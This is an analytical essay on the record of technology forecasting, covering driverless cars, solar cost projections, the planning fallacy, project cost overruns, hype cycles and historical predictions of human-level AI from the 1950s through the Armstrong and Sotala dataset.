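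Individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The institute points out that many questions suited these rules because they concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change rule, but none that they beat trend extrapolation.

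### Driverless cars

In the 2010s, carmakers and technology companies made many promises about driverless cars, most with target dates around 2020. In 2013 Nissan said it would have several affordable self-driving models ready by 2020. Ford announced in 2016 that it would put large numbers of cars without steering wheels or pedals into a ride-hailing service in 2021. The same year, Lyft's co-founder John Zimmer expected self-driving cars to provide most of the company's rides within five years, and private car ownership to all but end in major American cities by 2025. Elon Musk said in April 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year.

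None of this happened on time. Ford gave up on Argo AI, the company it had backed to develop the software, in 2022.

In October 2020, however, Google's sister company Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the general public in the suburbs of Phoenix. Under Kott and Perconti's rule, a forecast of driverless taxis by 2020 would count as entirely true. The forecasts about deployment were wrong by many years, although those about capability were roughly right.

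By November 2026 Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). This is a real business, but it provides only about one ride a week for every 680 Americans. The million robotaxis Musk predicted would have provided fourteen times as many rides if each had given just one a day.

Waymo's driverless cars seem to drive well. The company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, found 82 percent fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers. But proving this takes a long time because fatal accidents are rare. There is roughly one death for every 80 million miles driven on American roads, so even 270 million miles are too few for a firm comparison of deaths.

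Unusual situations still cause trouble for driverless cars. On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a stretch closed for construction and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but kept running on city streets. Carscoops reported that by the end of the month Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix.

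A human driver who had never seen that closure would probably have understood it. Engineers can get a car through ordinary traffic fairly quickly and then spend ten years on cases like this, which are individually rare but together come up all the time. This seems the most likely reason for the delay. Someone who watched a smooth demonstration in 2015 saw the common cases and couldn't judge how many rare ones remained.

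### Solar power

Forecasts of solar power costs for the 2010s were too pessimistic. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way et al., 2022) collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020, all from the large models of energy and the economy that governments use to plan climate policy. The projections averaged a fall of 2.6 percent a year, and all were below 6 percent. Costs actually fell by about 15 percent a year.

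The gap looks modest until it compounds over ten years.

| Fall per year | Cost after ten years, if it starts at 100 |
| --- | --- |
| 2.6% (average projection) | 77 |
| 6% (above every projection) | 54 |
| 15% (what happened) | 20 |

The models also underestimated how many solar panels people would install, and the two mistakes reinforce each other. Engineers have known since the 1930s that the cost of many products falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. This is Wright's law:

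*C* = *C*₀ (*x* / *x*₀)^(−*b*)

Here *C* is the cost of a unit, *x* is the total made so far, and *C*₀ and *x*₀ are their starting values. Each doubling of *x* multiplies the cost by 2^(−*b*). If *b* is 0.32, one doubling cuts the cost by about 20 percent, and ten doublings cut it to about 11 percent of its starting value. A model that assumes few panels will be made therefore projects a high cost per panel, which in turn seems to justify the assumption.

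Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, tested whether simple formulas would have done better than asking experts. They took six energy technologies, went back to various years in the past, made the forecasts that each method would have given, and compared them with the real costs in 2019. Some of the formulas used Wright's law. Others used a version of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage every year however many units people make. (When production grows at a constant rate, the two give the same curve.)

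The formulas' median forecasts were closer to the actual costs than the experts' were, and their ranges contained those costs more often. But every method, including the formulas, underestimated progress in almost all the technologies. Meng and colleagues think this is probably because new policies and market forces changed the whole energy sector, which no one could have predicted from past trends.

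Experts may also hold back because a steep forecast sounds foolish. "Experts risk getting laughed out of the room" if they predict an 80 percent fall in costs in ten years, the energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz, even though solar costs had fallen that much. Company founders face the opposite pressure, because they need a striking date to raise money. Gambhir also warned that costs could stop falling, and solar prices did rise for a while in 2021, when polysilicon, the raw material for most panels, became much more expensive.

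Quartz notes that people also adopted renewable energy more slowly than its falling cost would suggest, because of politics and resistance from established energy companies. This is compatible with the models' mistake, since people installed more panels than the models projected but fewer than the price alone would have justified.

### What separates the late from the early

The best-supported difference between more and less accurate forecasts is whether forecasters had a measured trend to extend. Trend extrapolation did well in Mullins's study, the energy cost tests and the 2022 tournament, and Albright attributed the success of the computer forecasts to a visible trend. By 2010, forecasters had decades of annual prices for solar panels. Nobody had a similar series for the price of fusion electricity or the share of strange situations a driverless car could handle.

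Forecasts based on a trend can still be wrong. Fusion's triple product doubled every 1.8 years for three decades and then nearly stopped growing. Kurzweil mistakenly saw accelerating growth in data that showed a slow, fairly steady rise.

Small, standard units may help too. A factory makes millions of solar panels and can improve the next batch within weeks, while each new fusion experiment can take decades. The formulas that Meng and colleagues tested give lower 2030 costs than experts do for more modular technologies, which are built from many identical small parts. Those costs are still forecasts, however, and green hydrogen already fits the pattern badly. Manufacturers can build electrolysers, the devices that split water into hydrogen and oxygen, as fairly standard units, yet green hydrogen cost far more in 2024 than forecasters had expected.

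The consequences of a mistake matter too, as they did for image generators. An AI system can miss one olympiad problem in six and still win a gold medal, but a driverless car has to be far more reliable. Driverless cars were late even though they run on software, which people often think of as the fast-moving part of technology.

The comparison is also difficult because the milestones differ. The AI results that beat the forecasts were all test scores, while the failed promises about driverless cars and carbon capture concerned widespread use. Part of the apparent contrast between fast and slow technologies may reflect the usual gap between what a technology can do and how widely it is used. Solar power doesn't fit this explanation, because its market price fell faster than forecast.

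It is unclear whether information technology is more predictable than other technologies. Albright found that it was, as did Kott and Perconti. Fye and colleagues saw a similar pattern for computers and robots, but of the nine attributes they tested, only the forecasting method and the length of the forecast had a statistically significant effect. In the 2022 tournament, AI was one of the subjects people forecast least accurately.

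These patterns all come from explaining outcomes that were already known, and solar power and driverless cars stand out partly because their forecasts were so far off. A better test would sort technologies by trend, unit size and the consequences of error before anyone knows how they turn out. The tournament will provide a small test of this kind in 2030, when its next questions on AI, green hydrogen and carbon capture resolve.

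## Why do claims of imminent breakthroughs keep coming back?

Researchers who checked old forecasts of technologies that eventually arrived found that about as many gave dates that were too late as too early. Yet the forecasts that reach the public mostly put fusion plants or driverless cars a few years away. People who build a technology may honestly misjudge their schedules, or they may give early dates to raise money. Even if every forecaster were honest and unbiased, the public could still hear mainly the forecasts that are too early.

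### Misjudging one's own schedule

The planning fallacy is the tendency to expect one's own project to finish sooner than similar projects have finished. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, measured it by telephoning 37 psychology students who were close to finishing an honours thesis. They asked each student to estimate realistically when they would submit it, and then to give the dates they would expect if everything went as well as possible and as badly as possible.

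| | Average prediction | Students who finished by then |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everything goes as well as possible | 27.4 days | 11% |
| Best estimate | 33.9 days | 30% |
| Everything goes as badly as possible | 48.6 days | 49% |

The students took 55.5 days on average, excluding four who still hadn't finished two semesters later. About half missed even their worst-case date. Their estimates were still somewhat informative, since students who gave later dates also tended to finish later.

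In a classroom survey, students said they had finished about two-thirds of their past projects later than expected. But when Buehler and his colleagues asked students to think aloud while predicting when they would finish a project, the students described how they would do the work and rarely mentioned how long similar work had taken them before. When they explained earlier delays, they tended to blame circumstances that seemed unlikely to recur.

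Outsiders made the opposite mistake and overestimated how long the work would take. Students predicted they would finish a computer assignment in 5.5 days and took 6.8, while other students asked to predict their finishing times said 8.5. If the planning fallacy explains early dates for new technologies, the people building them should be too optimistic and outsiders should not. That doesn't always hold, since the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament were far too optimistic about carbon capture plants even though they weren't building them.

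The effect also seems too small to explain fusion's record. The theses took about 1.6 times as long as predicted. Stretching Homi Bhabha's two-decade forecast by the same factor would move his date from 1975 to 1988, but no controlled experiment passed a gain of one until 2022. The factor could be larger for something nobody has done before, but we can't learn that from a study of theses.

### Promising too much on purpose

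Some promoters may know that their figures are wrong. In *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002) compared the actual costs of 258 transport projects in 20 countries with the estimates available when the authorities approved them. Costs exceeded the estimate in 86 percent of projects. The average overrun was 28 percent overall, 45 percent for railways, 34 percent for bridges and tunnels, and 20 percent for roads. These figures cover only costs, but a promoter who needs approval has much the same reason to understate how long a project will take.

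Flyvbjerg and his colleagues concluded that the best explanation for the overruns was lying. They argued that honest forecasters should overestimate costs about as often as they underestimate them, and should make fewer mistakes with experience. But overruns were as large at the end of the 70 years they studied as at the beginning. They also relied on Martin Wachs's interviews with officials, consultants and planners about American public transport projects. Many said they had had to "cook" their forecasts to satisfy their superiors. One planner had repeatedly lowered a project's cost estimate and raised its passenger forecast to please a local politician.

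This is strong evidence that some forecasters lie, but weaker evidence that lying explains most of the overruns. Flyvbjerg and colleagues say they haven't provided final proof, and Wachs admitted that most of the interview evidence was circumstantial. The argument from experience is the least convincing. Flyvbjerg and colleagues find it hard to believe that a whole profession could stay optimistic for 70 years without learning, yet Buehler and colleagues found that people can know they are usually late and still expect to be on time. Professionals have less of an excuse than students, because they can look up what earlier railways cost. Flyvbjerg's later paper, *From Nobel Prize to project management*, discusses both optimism bias and strategic misrepresentation, which means lying to get a project approved.

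One-sided errors can also arise without lying. If five cities honestly estimate the cost of a new railway, some too high and some too low, and the government funds the cheapest, it will usually pick a city whose estimate was too low. The railways it funds will therefore tend to go over budget. Flyvbjerg and colleagues point out that most American highway money goes to states by formula rather than competition, which might explain why roads have smaller overruns than railways. They take this as a sign that competition encourages lying, but we would expect the same pattern if every estimate were honest.

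Private documents would be better evidence of whether a company believes its own forecasts. They could show that it gave investors a much earlier date than it gave its engineers, and so misled somebody, or that it gave both the same wrong date and was probably just mistaken. Outsiders rarely see such documents from fusion or AI companies, and leaders in both industries raise money using their forecasts.

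### How honest forecasts produce early headlines

The railway example also works for dates. Suppose twenty teams are working on a technology that will arrive in exactly 30 years. Their estimates are honest, with no tendency to be too early or too late, and have a standard deviation of 10 years. If the estimates are normally distributed, about two-thirds will fall between 20 and 40 years, and the average will be close to 30.

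A journalist is unlikely to write about the average. "Fusion in 30 years" is old news, while a team that expects to succeed in a decade makes a good story. The lowest of twenty random draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.87 standard deviations below the mean, so the earliest estimate averages

30 − 1.87 × 10 ≈ 11 years

The more teams there are, the earlier this date becomes, even if the technology is no closer.

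| Number of teams | Average of the earliest estimate |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 30 years |
| 5 | 18 years |
| 10 | 15 years |
| 20 | 11 years |
| 50 | 8 years |
| 100 | 5 years |

A field that grows from a few government laboratories to dozens of companies, as fusion has, should produce bolder headlines even if nobody becomes more optimistic.

The headline date also slips. After ten years, the technology is 20 years away. If the teams' errors have shrunk in proportion, the earliest estimate is now about 7.6 years, which moves the promised date from year 11 to year 18. After another ten years, it moves to year 24. Readers have now seen two promises fail and a third replace them, and they may reasonably conclude that the whole field exaggerates, even though the average estimate was right all along.

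Real teams read the same papers and share some of the same mistakes, which makes the effect smaller. If the correlation between any two teams' errors is 0.5, the earliest of twenty estimates averages about 17 years instead of 11. Selection also can't fully explain the fusion forecasts. Takeda and colleagues fitted their trend lines to all the forecasts they found, not just the earliest, and the predicted dates still moved later.

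Selection also affects who makes forecasts. Someone who thinks fusion is fifty years away probably won't start a fusion company, so the founders a journalist can interview are more optimistic than physicists in general. This can happen without any dishonesty. A fairly simple remedy is to ask how many other people have made a forecast and look for the median.

### From the laboratory to the newspaper

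People often blame journalists for exaggerating science. To find out where exaggeration begins, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) compared 462 press releases on health research, issued by 20 leading British universities in 2011, with the scientific papers they described and the 668 news stories that resulted. Their study, *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, counted a claim as exaggerated if it went beyond those in the original paper.

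| Type of exaggeration | Press releases with it | News stories with it, if the release had it | News stories with it, if the release did not |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More direct advice than in the paper | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Stronger claims of cause from a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Stronger claims about humans from studies of animals, cells or simulations | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Much of the exaggeration was therefore already in the press releases that journalists received. Scientists share the responsibility because they approve these releases, as the follow-up study *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (2016) points out. The comparison doesn't prove that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news, since a scientist who oversells a result in a press release may also do so in an interview.

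Exaggeration seemed to bring universities little extra news coverage. Of the releases with exaggerated advice, 59 percent led to at least one news story, compared with 52 percent of the others. The gaps for the other two types of exaggeration were also about seven percentage points, and none of the three was statistically significant. Sumner and colleagues reasonably see little evidence that exaggeration attracts coverage, but their data are compatible with a moderate benefit. Careful wording didn't seem to put journalists off. Releases with a caveat about cause and effect got coverage 69 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for those without one, though few releases had any caveats.

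Some of the same researchers later found that fewer press releases overstated cause and effect after this work came out (*Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (2020)). So universities can apparently exaggerate less, whatever caused the drop.

All of this concerns health claims, not dates. Researchers could test whether the press also makes breakthroughs sound closer than they are by comparing the predicted date in a technical paper with the dates in its press release and news coverage. If the dates matched, the press would be passing on the scientists' optimism without adding to it.

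### Promises that bring in money

Sociologists have studied promises more as tools for getting things done than as predictions. Borup, Brown and colleagues call expectations "wishful enactments of a desired future" (*The sociology of expectations in science and technology*, 2006, quoted in Shi and Herniman, *The role of expectation in innovation evolution*, 2023). According to a founding article in the sociology of expectations, quoted by Nerlich (2017), expectations attract allies and help to build "mutually binding obligations and agendas".

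Harro van Lente described in 1993 how one promise about a technology leads to another. A researcher promises that a new technology will solve an important problem. Funders provide money and turn the promise into requirements, such as a prototype by a certain year. The researcher now has to meet those requirements, but the funders are also committed, because they have defended the project to others and don't want to write off what they have spent. If the prototype is late, both sides have reasons to agree on a new date. That new promise brings in more money and new obligations.

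Such promises can also come true. *The past futures of techno-scientific promises* (Joly and Le Renard, 2021) describes how French farm leaders, plant breeders and civil servants promoted hybrid corn after the Second World War. The government planned to raise yields by a third between 1948 and 1952. The Marshall Plan paid for American seed, the growers' association organized seed production in France, and state researchers bred varieties suited to French conditions. None of these groups could have done much alone, and the promise gave them a reason to act together.

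Joly and Le Renard also explain why promoters oversell. A technology has to look radically new to seem worth funding, but it has to build on what people already know works to seem credible. Promoters have to persuade several audiences at once, and the work usually takes longer than they expected, so disappointment is likely.

According to *A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003), expectations matter most when a technology hasn't yet proved useful and still needs investment. Fusion has been in this position for seventy years. Companies that make image generators also raise money on promises, but anyone can try their products and see whether they work.

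The theory is plausible, but it rests largely on case studies, and it fits so many outcomes that it is hard to test. It can explain both the success of hybrid corn, because a promise attracted resources, and the survival of a failed technology, because a new promise replaced the old one. It would count against the theory if scientists gave the same dates in funding applications as in anonymous surveys, where they have nothing to gain, or if funders regularly abandoned projects after one missed date.

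### Does disappointment lead to success?

The best-known picture of these ups and downs is the hype cycle, a curve of expectations over time that the research firm Gartner first published in 1995. A new technology attracts attention, and expectations climb to a "peak of inflated expectations". When early users find problems, expectations fall into a "trough of disillusionment". People then learn what the technology is good for, and it gradually becomes part of ordinary business.

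Railways are a good example. British investors put large sums into railway shares in the nineteenth century, the market crashed, and the companies used the capital they had raised to build much of the network. Similarly, the 2000 crash destroyed 135 big dotcom companies, but telecoms firms had already laid the fibre-optic cables that later carried internet traffic.

These examples come from *The Economist*'s *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024), which also showed that they are unusual. Using Gartner's records of where it had placed each technology, the magazine estimated that perhaps a fifth of technologies go through the whole cycle. Cloud computing and social media became popular without a bust. Of the technologies that fell into the trough, six in ten never recovered. If both estimates are about right, only about half of all technologies enter the trough.

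Other reviews of Gartner's record are also critical. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, found inconsistencies in its reports. Icon Ventures' *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Gartner Hype Cycles* says Gartner's predictions of where technologies stood in the cycle have held up "not that well". According to *Worth Reading* (2020), this analysis, by the investor Michael Mullany, also found that some major technologies became mainstream with hardly anyone noticing.

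There is some evidence for the pattern in particular fields. Shi and Herniman describe a study of several thousand public statements about biofuels in the Netherlands between 2000 and 2008, which found signs of a hype cycle for all three fuels it covered. But expectations have no standard measure, so researchers have used patents, news coverage and web searches, which don't necessarily rise and fall together.

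It is also hard to tell at the time where a technology is on the curve. When *The Economist* published its analysis in August 2024, AI shares had fallen and only about 5 percent of American companies used AI to produce goods or services, so the trough seemed close. *Has the AI hype peaked?*, from the Spanish business school Esade, later found that generative AI had kept growing strongly and venture capital investment in it was still rising.

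The hype cycle can make failure look like progress, because a company with a disappointing product can say that it has reached the trough and that success comes next. By *The Economist*'s estimate, that prediction would be wrong more often than right.

### Why missed dates cost so little

A forecaster usually benefits from a promise immediately, while the deadline may be decades away. Homi Bhabha predicted in 1955 that controlled fusion would be achieved within two decades, and he died in 1966, nine years before the deadline. Even when the forecaster is still around, the officials who approved the money have often moved on, and new investors are more interested in the next machine than in the old forecast.

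When a technology fails, its promoters nearly always have an excuse. *Democracy versus innovation* (2019) observes that they blame too little money, too many laws or a society that wasn't ready. Some of these excuses are true, which makes them hard to dismiss. Fusion researchers, for example, did get much less money than their plans required. A forecaster can also change the goal, as Helion did when it stopped promising net electricity from its prototype.

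Flyvbjerg and colleagues write that the penalties for excessive optimism are "generally insignificant", and they recommend financial, professional or even criminal penalties for errors that forecasters could have foreseen. Such penalties might work for railways, where forecasts can be compared with hundreds of earlier projects. For a first fusion plant, it would be very hard to prove that an error was foreseeable, and forecasters might just respond to the threat by being vague.

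Admitting that a technology is far off can harm a research program more than missing a predicted date. In the 1980s, the Department of Energy's admission that fusion was still decades away seems to have put Congress off more than any broken promise did. A laboratory director who has seen this happen has an obvious reason to predict fusion within twenty years next time.

### Which misses do people remember?

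Few people remember that speech recognition was late. Machine Learning Times' *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016) notes that it seemed almost ready on Gartner's first hype cycle in 1995 but took decades longer to mature. Now that people can talk to their phones, they have little reason to think about the delay. The same chart included "emergent computing", which has vanished from public discussion. Hardly anyone noticed that it never came, because few people were waiting for it.

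People still want fusion power, they still don't have it, and somebody promises it again every few years. Each new promise prompts people to repeat the old joke. A promise is probably also easier to remember if people can picture it, such as a star in a bottle or a car without a steering wheel. Forecasts that were too pessimistic don't leave people waiting for something they were promised. When solar panels became far cheaper than the models had projected, buyers benefited from the lower prices and had no reason to look up the old projections.

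This explanation is a guess, since none of these studies tested what the public remembers. If it is right, people who judge forecasters by the failures they remember will be too sceptical, because they will have forgotten the technologies that arrived late or early.

### Can optimism be useful?

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the classic defence of optimism in his 1967 essay "The Principle of the Hiding Hand". He argued that people underestimate both how difficult a project will be and how good they will be at solving problems once they have started. The two mistakes can cancel out, so that people complete useful projects they would never have begun if they had known about the difficulties.

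Flyvbjerg disagrees with Hirschman. "The Fallacy of Beneficial Ignorance" (2016), which *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (2021) cites, tested Hirschman's idea. Flyvbjerg and colleagues had already explained the problem in the study of transport costs. If a promoter understates the cost of a railway, the government may build one that isn't worth having, or build it instead of something better. Successful projects that began with a mistake are easy to find and make good stories, but people can't see the better projects that were never built because the money went elsewhere.

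The argument for optimism is stronger for research than for railways. A failed experiment can still teach other scientists something, and a technology that works can be worth thousands of times what the research cost. In principle, funders can recognize this without being promised false dates. A $100 million project with a 5 percent chance of producing $10 billion in benefits would produce $500 million in benefits on average, so a scientist could ask for the money and admit that the project will probably fail.

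Few politicians want to defend a project that will probably fail, or one that will succeed long after they have left office, so starting such work may require some optimism. The National Ignition Facility reached ignition twelve years later than its managers had planned. If they had given the true date when they first asked for money, Congress might have refused to fund it, although Congress also wanted the facility for weapons research.

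## How good were forecasts of AI before 2016?

In 1957 Herbert Simon told a meeting of operations researchers that the world now had machines "that think, that learn, and that create". Simon, Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw had written a program that found proofs of mathematical theorems. Based on such work, Simon and Newell made four predictions for the next ten years. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints them. The other forecasts in the table come from a review for Open Philanthropy by Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down the original sources of many early AI predictions to read them in context.

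| Year | Who | Prediction | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1957 | Simon and Newell | Within ten years a computer "will be the world's chess champion" | Happened in 1997, 30 years late |
| 1957 | Simon and Newell | Within ten years a computer "will discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem" | Not by 1967 |
| 1957 | Simon and Newell | Within ten years a computer will write music that critics accept as having "considerable aesthetic value" | Depends on the critic |
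| 1957 | Simon and Newell | Within ten years most theories in psychology will be computer programs or statements about them | Not by 1967 |
| 1960 | Simon | By about 1980, machines will be able to do "any work that a man can do" | Not by 1980 |
| 1962 | I. J. Good, mathematician | Machines will start an explosive development in science around 1978 | No |
| 1967 | Marvin Minsky, AI researcher | "Within a generation" the problem of creating AI "will be substantially solved" | Not by the late 1990s |
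| 1970 | Minsky, as quoted in *Life* | A machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years | Not by 1978; Minsky denied saying it |

Simon and Newell's forecast about music may have been nearly true when they made it, since Simon mentioned that a competent judge already found one computer's compositions interesting. The others are much harder to defend. When the theorem forecast came true depends on which theorems count as important. The Millennium Prize problem that OpenAI's system solved in 2026 surely counts, but that was 59 years after the deadline. In an email exchange, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), Simon called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again.

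In 1959, I. J. Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or between 13 and 30 years. By 1970 he expected a machine far cleverer than any human in about 1994, give or take ten years. That was 16 years later than the date he had given in 1962, so his forecast had slipped by two years for every year that passed. Even the latest dates in his ranges have passed.

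### Two quotations at their source

Simon wrote his "any work" sentence in a 1960 essay about whether machines would manage corporations, though critics often date it to 1965. In the same passage he expected people to keep their greatest comparative advantage in flexible physical work, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face service, so Muehlhauser thinks it's unclear whether Simon was predicting human-level AI. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, finds that the essay's predictions about work in 1985 hold up remarkably well.

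This defence works only for what Simon said about jobs. Comparative advantage depends on relative cost, so people can have a comparative advantage in some tasks even if machines are better at everything. Simon could therefore expect, without contradicting himself, that machines would be able to do all human work and that people would keep working. His forecast of what machines would be able to do was still wrong.

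Minsky has a better excuse for the quotation from *Life*. *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970) reported that he had predicted a machine that could "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics". Minsky denied saying this and wrote a long rebuttal. Bert Raphael, who worked on the robot in the article, said Darrach had made up quotations and described things he never saw. The article also misspelled the name of the robot, Shakey, and called Alan Turing "Ronald".

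Minsky later said he had really agreed with his colleague John McCarthy, who thought an intelligent system would take between four and four hundred years. But the earliest record Muehlhauser could find of Minsky saying so is from 1981, after the early optimism had failed. Nobody disputes the 1967 forecast, which Minsky published himself.

### Did other researchers agree?

Most early AI papers didn't mention how soon human-level AI might arrive. The best evidence of what ordinary researchers thought is a survey, published in 1973, of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near the field. Asked when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human, 27 percent said within 20 years, 32 percent said in 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent said in more than 50. No such system existed by about 2022, when the 50 years ended, so nearly six in ten had predicted it too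 early. But only about a quarter were nearly as optimistic as Simon and Minsky. The survey came after some early disappointments, so researchers may well have been more hopeful in 1960. It also didn't measure how confident respondents were, as the larger surveys from 2016 on would.

Some eminent people were cautious from the start. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that the question of machines becoming smarter than people was "a long way in the future". At a panel discussion in 1961, McCarthy and Minsky tried to persuade John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, to expect more of computers. Minsky bet that an IBM 704, a computer millions of times slower than a modern phone, could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. Pierce replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?"

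### What the sceptics got wrong

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote the best-known early attack on AI, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, in 1965. Muehlhauser expected a poor argument but concluded that Dreyfus was largely right about the methods of the 1960s, and for roughly the right reasons. But Dreyfus often wrote that a task was impossible for a "digital computer" when his argument covered only computers programmed with those methods. Today's AI runs on digital computers, so the claim as he worded it was wrong. According to a talk by Stuart Armstrong, who studies AI forecasts, Dreyfus also claimed that AI had nearly reached the limit of its potential.

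Mortimer Taube, a librarian, argued in 1961 that computers couldn't translate because translation requires intuition. People now use machine translation every day, whether or not it involves anything like intuition.

The most influential sceptic was James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician from outside the field. Britain's Science Research Council asked him for an independent opinion, and he spent two months reading and talking to researchers. In the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), he wrote that no part of AI had produced the major impact its researchers had promised. He mainly blamed the "combinatorial explosion", the rapid growth in the number of possibilities a program must consider as a problem gets bigger. If every chess position offers 30 moves, looking four moves ahead means examining 30⁴, or 810,000, sequences, and looking eight moves ahead means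 examining about 656 billion. A computer 900 times as fast could search only two moves further in the same time. A program that worked well on a small demonstration could therefore fail completely on a realistic problem.

Lighthill wrote that handwriting recognition "appears completely out of reach", that the large sums spent on recognizing ordinary speech had been "wholly wasted", and that the outlook for commercially useful translation was poor. Software now does all three. He also expected AI to split within 25 years into separate specialties, each closer to its own applications than to the others. The field has not split, and a single model can now handle text, speech and pictures.

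Lighthill did much better on the most important date, when general-purpose AI would arrive. He wrote that researchers had generally concluded that nobody would develop a general system able to learn from a large body of knowledge in the twentieth century. "Able and respected scientists" had written to him that an all-purpose intelligence was possible in the 1980s and that machines might surpass human intelligence by 2000. Lighthill was right that it would take longer, but he was too quick to conclude from 25 years of failed methods that there were things computers could never do well.

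McCarthy defended the field in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, his review of Lighthill's survey (McCarthy, 1974). He objected that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that much of their work aimed to reduce it. But he admitted that some people had been "briefly over-optimistic", and asked the inventors of new general methods to express their hopes "in a more guarded form". McCarthy himself lost a £250 bet that there would be better chess programs by 1978.

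### How much did broken promises cost?

AI winters are periods when funding for AI falls sharply. Overpromising helped cause the first one, but the funding cuts of the 1960s and 1970s had several other causes.

Machine translation is the clearest case of disappointment leading to cuts. In 1966 an official American review found that no one had produced a machine translation of general scientific text and that there was no immediate prospect of one. The government then cancelled its funding for translation projects. Funding for neural networks dwindled for a different reason, after Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that simple networks had serious limits. Congress also passed the Mansfield Amendment, which would have hurt AI laboratories even if nobody had made promises about AI, because it required the Pentagon's research agency to favour work with a military purpose over basic research.

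The British government ended support for AI at all but two universities after Lighthill's report. According to an overview published with the report, the loss of confidence lasted almost a decade. Historians don't agree that the 1970s were an AI winter everywhere. Nils Nilsson, who worked on Shakey, called roughly 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes", because the promise of useful applications kept total funding up.

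The boom of the 1980s was in expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. One of them configured orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation and was saving it an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. Experienced researchers were uneasy, and at a panel in 1984 Drew McDermott warned that expectations were probably too high and that the field had to prevent an "AI Winter".

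The second AI winter came within a few years. Many companies found expert systems expensive to maintain and unreliable in cases that the rules didn't cover. The market for computers built specially for AI programs collapsed in 1987, partly because cheaper ordinary machines could run the same software. These were product failures, and Muehlhauser found little sign that researchers in the early 1980s were again promising human-level AI. The second winter is therefore poor evidence that researchers kept mispredicting when human-level AI would arrive.

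The lack of money also encouraged overpromising. Patrick Winston, who ran the AI laboratory at MIT, told *Fortune* in 1982 that when funding was hard to get, researchers had become "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration".

### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) covers more than the famous quotations. It uses 257 predictions about AI that two researchers at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had found by searching the literature since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong turned each of the 95 into a single year, using the midpoint of a range, the year to which a forecaster gave a 50 percent chance, or the median answer in a survey. When someone gave a date only for partial AI or for superintelligence, he used that date unchanged.

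Interpreting these forecasts takes a lot of judgement. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a later analysis of the same collection, points out that "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" could be read as dates 50 years apart, though the speakers probably meant much the same thing.

Of the 95 predictions, 34 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, a cluster resembling the one in fusion forecasts. This gives some support to the saying that AI is always twenty years away, but nearly two-thirds of the predictions fell outside that range, and predictions often differed by fifty years. Armstrong and Sotala found a similar pattern in 15 predictions that had already failed, which they took as a sign that newer forecasts might contain the same errors.

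Their most striking result was that experts and non-experts made nearly identical predictions. About 34 percent of the 62 expert predictions fell in the 16-to-25-year range, compared with 39 percent of the 33 non-expert predictions. This result came from a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data didn't record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column for whether a prediction *relied on* expert authority, and they agreed with her explanation. Several people, including Good and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups, and Darrach, the journalist from *Life*, was counted among the experts.

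Armstrong then compared groups based on what people did. The first two columns of figures below are his, and the medians are from AI Impacts.

| | AI expected 10–25 years ahead | AI expected more than 75 years ahead | Median date, predictions since 2000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
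| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |

The groups differ a good deal, although the last two medians are based on only six predictions each. People who work on general AI may know more about it, but someone who thought it was a century away would be less likely to choose that work. We can't tell from these figures which explanation matters more.

Armstrong and Sotala also tested the suspicion that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's remaining lifespan, only 12 gave a date within five years of the forecaster's expected death. AI Impacts reached a similar conclusion, finding practically no correlation (−0.017) between a forecaster's age and the predicted wait for AI. If the suspicion were right, a 30-year-old would typically predict a wait of about fifty years and a 70-year-old about ten.

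### How typical were the optimists?

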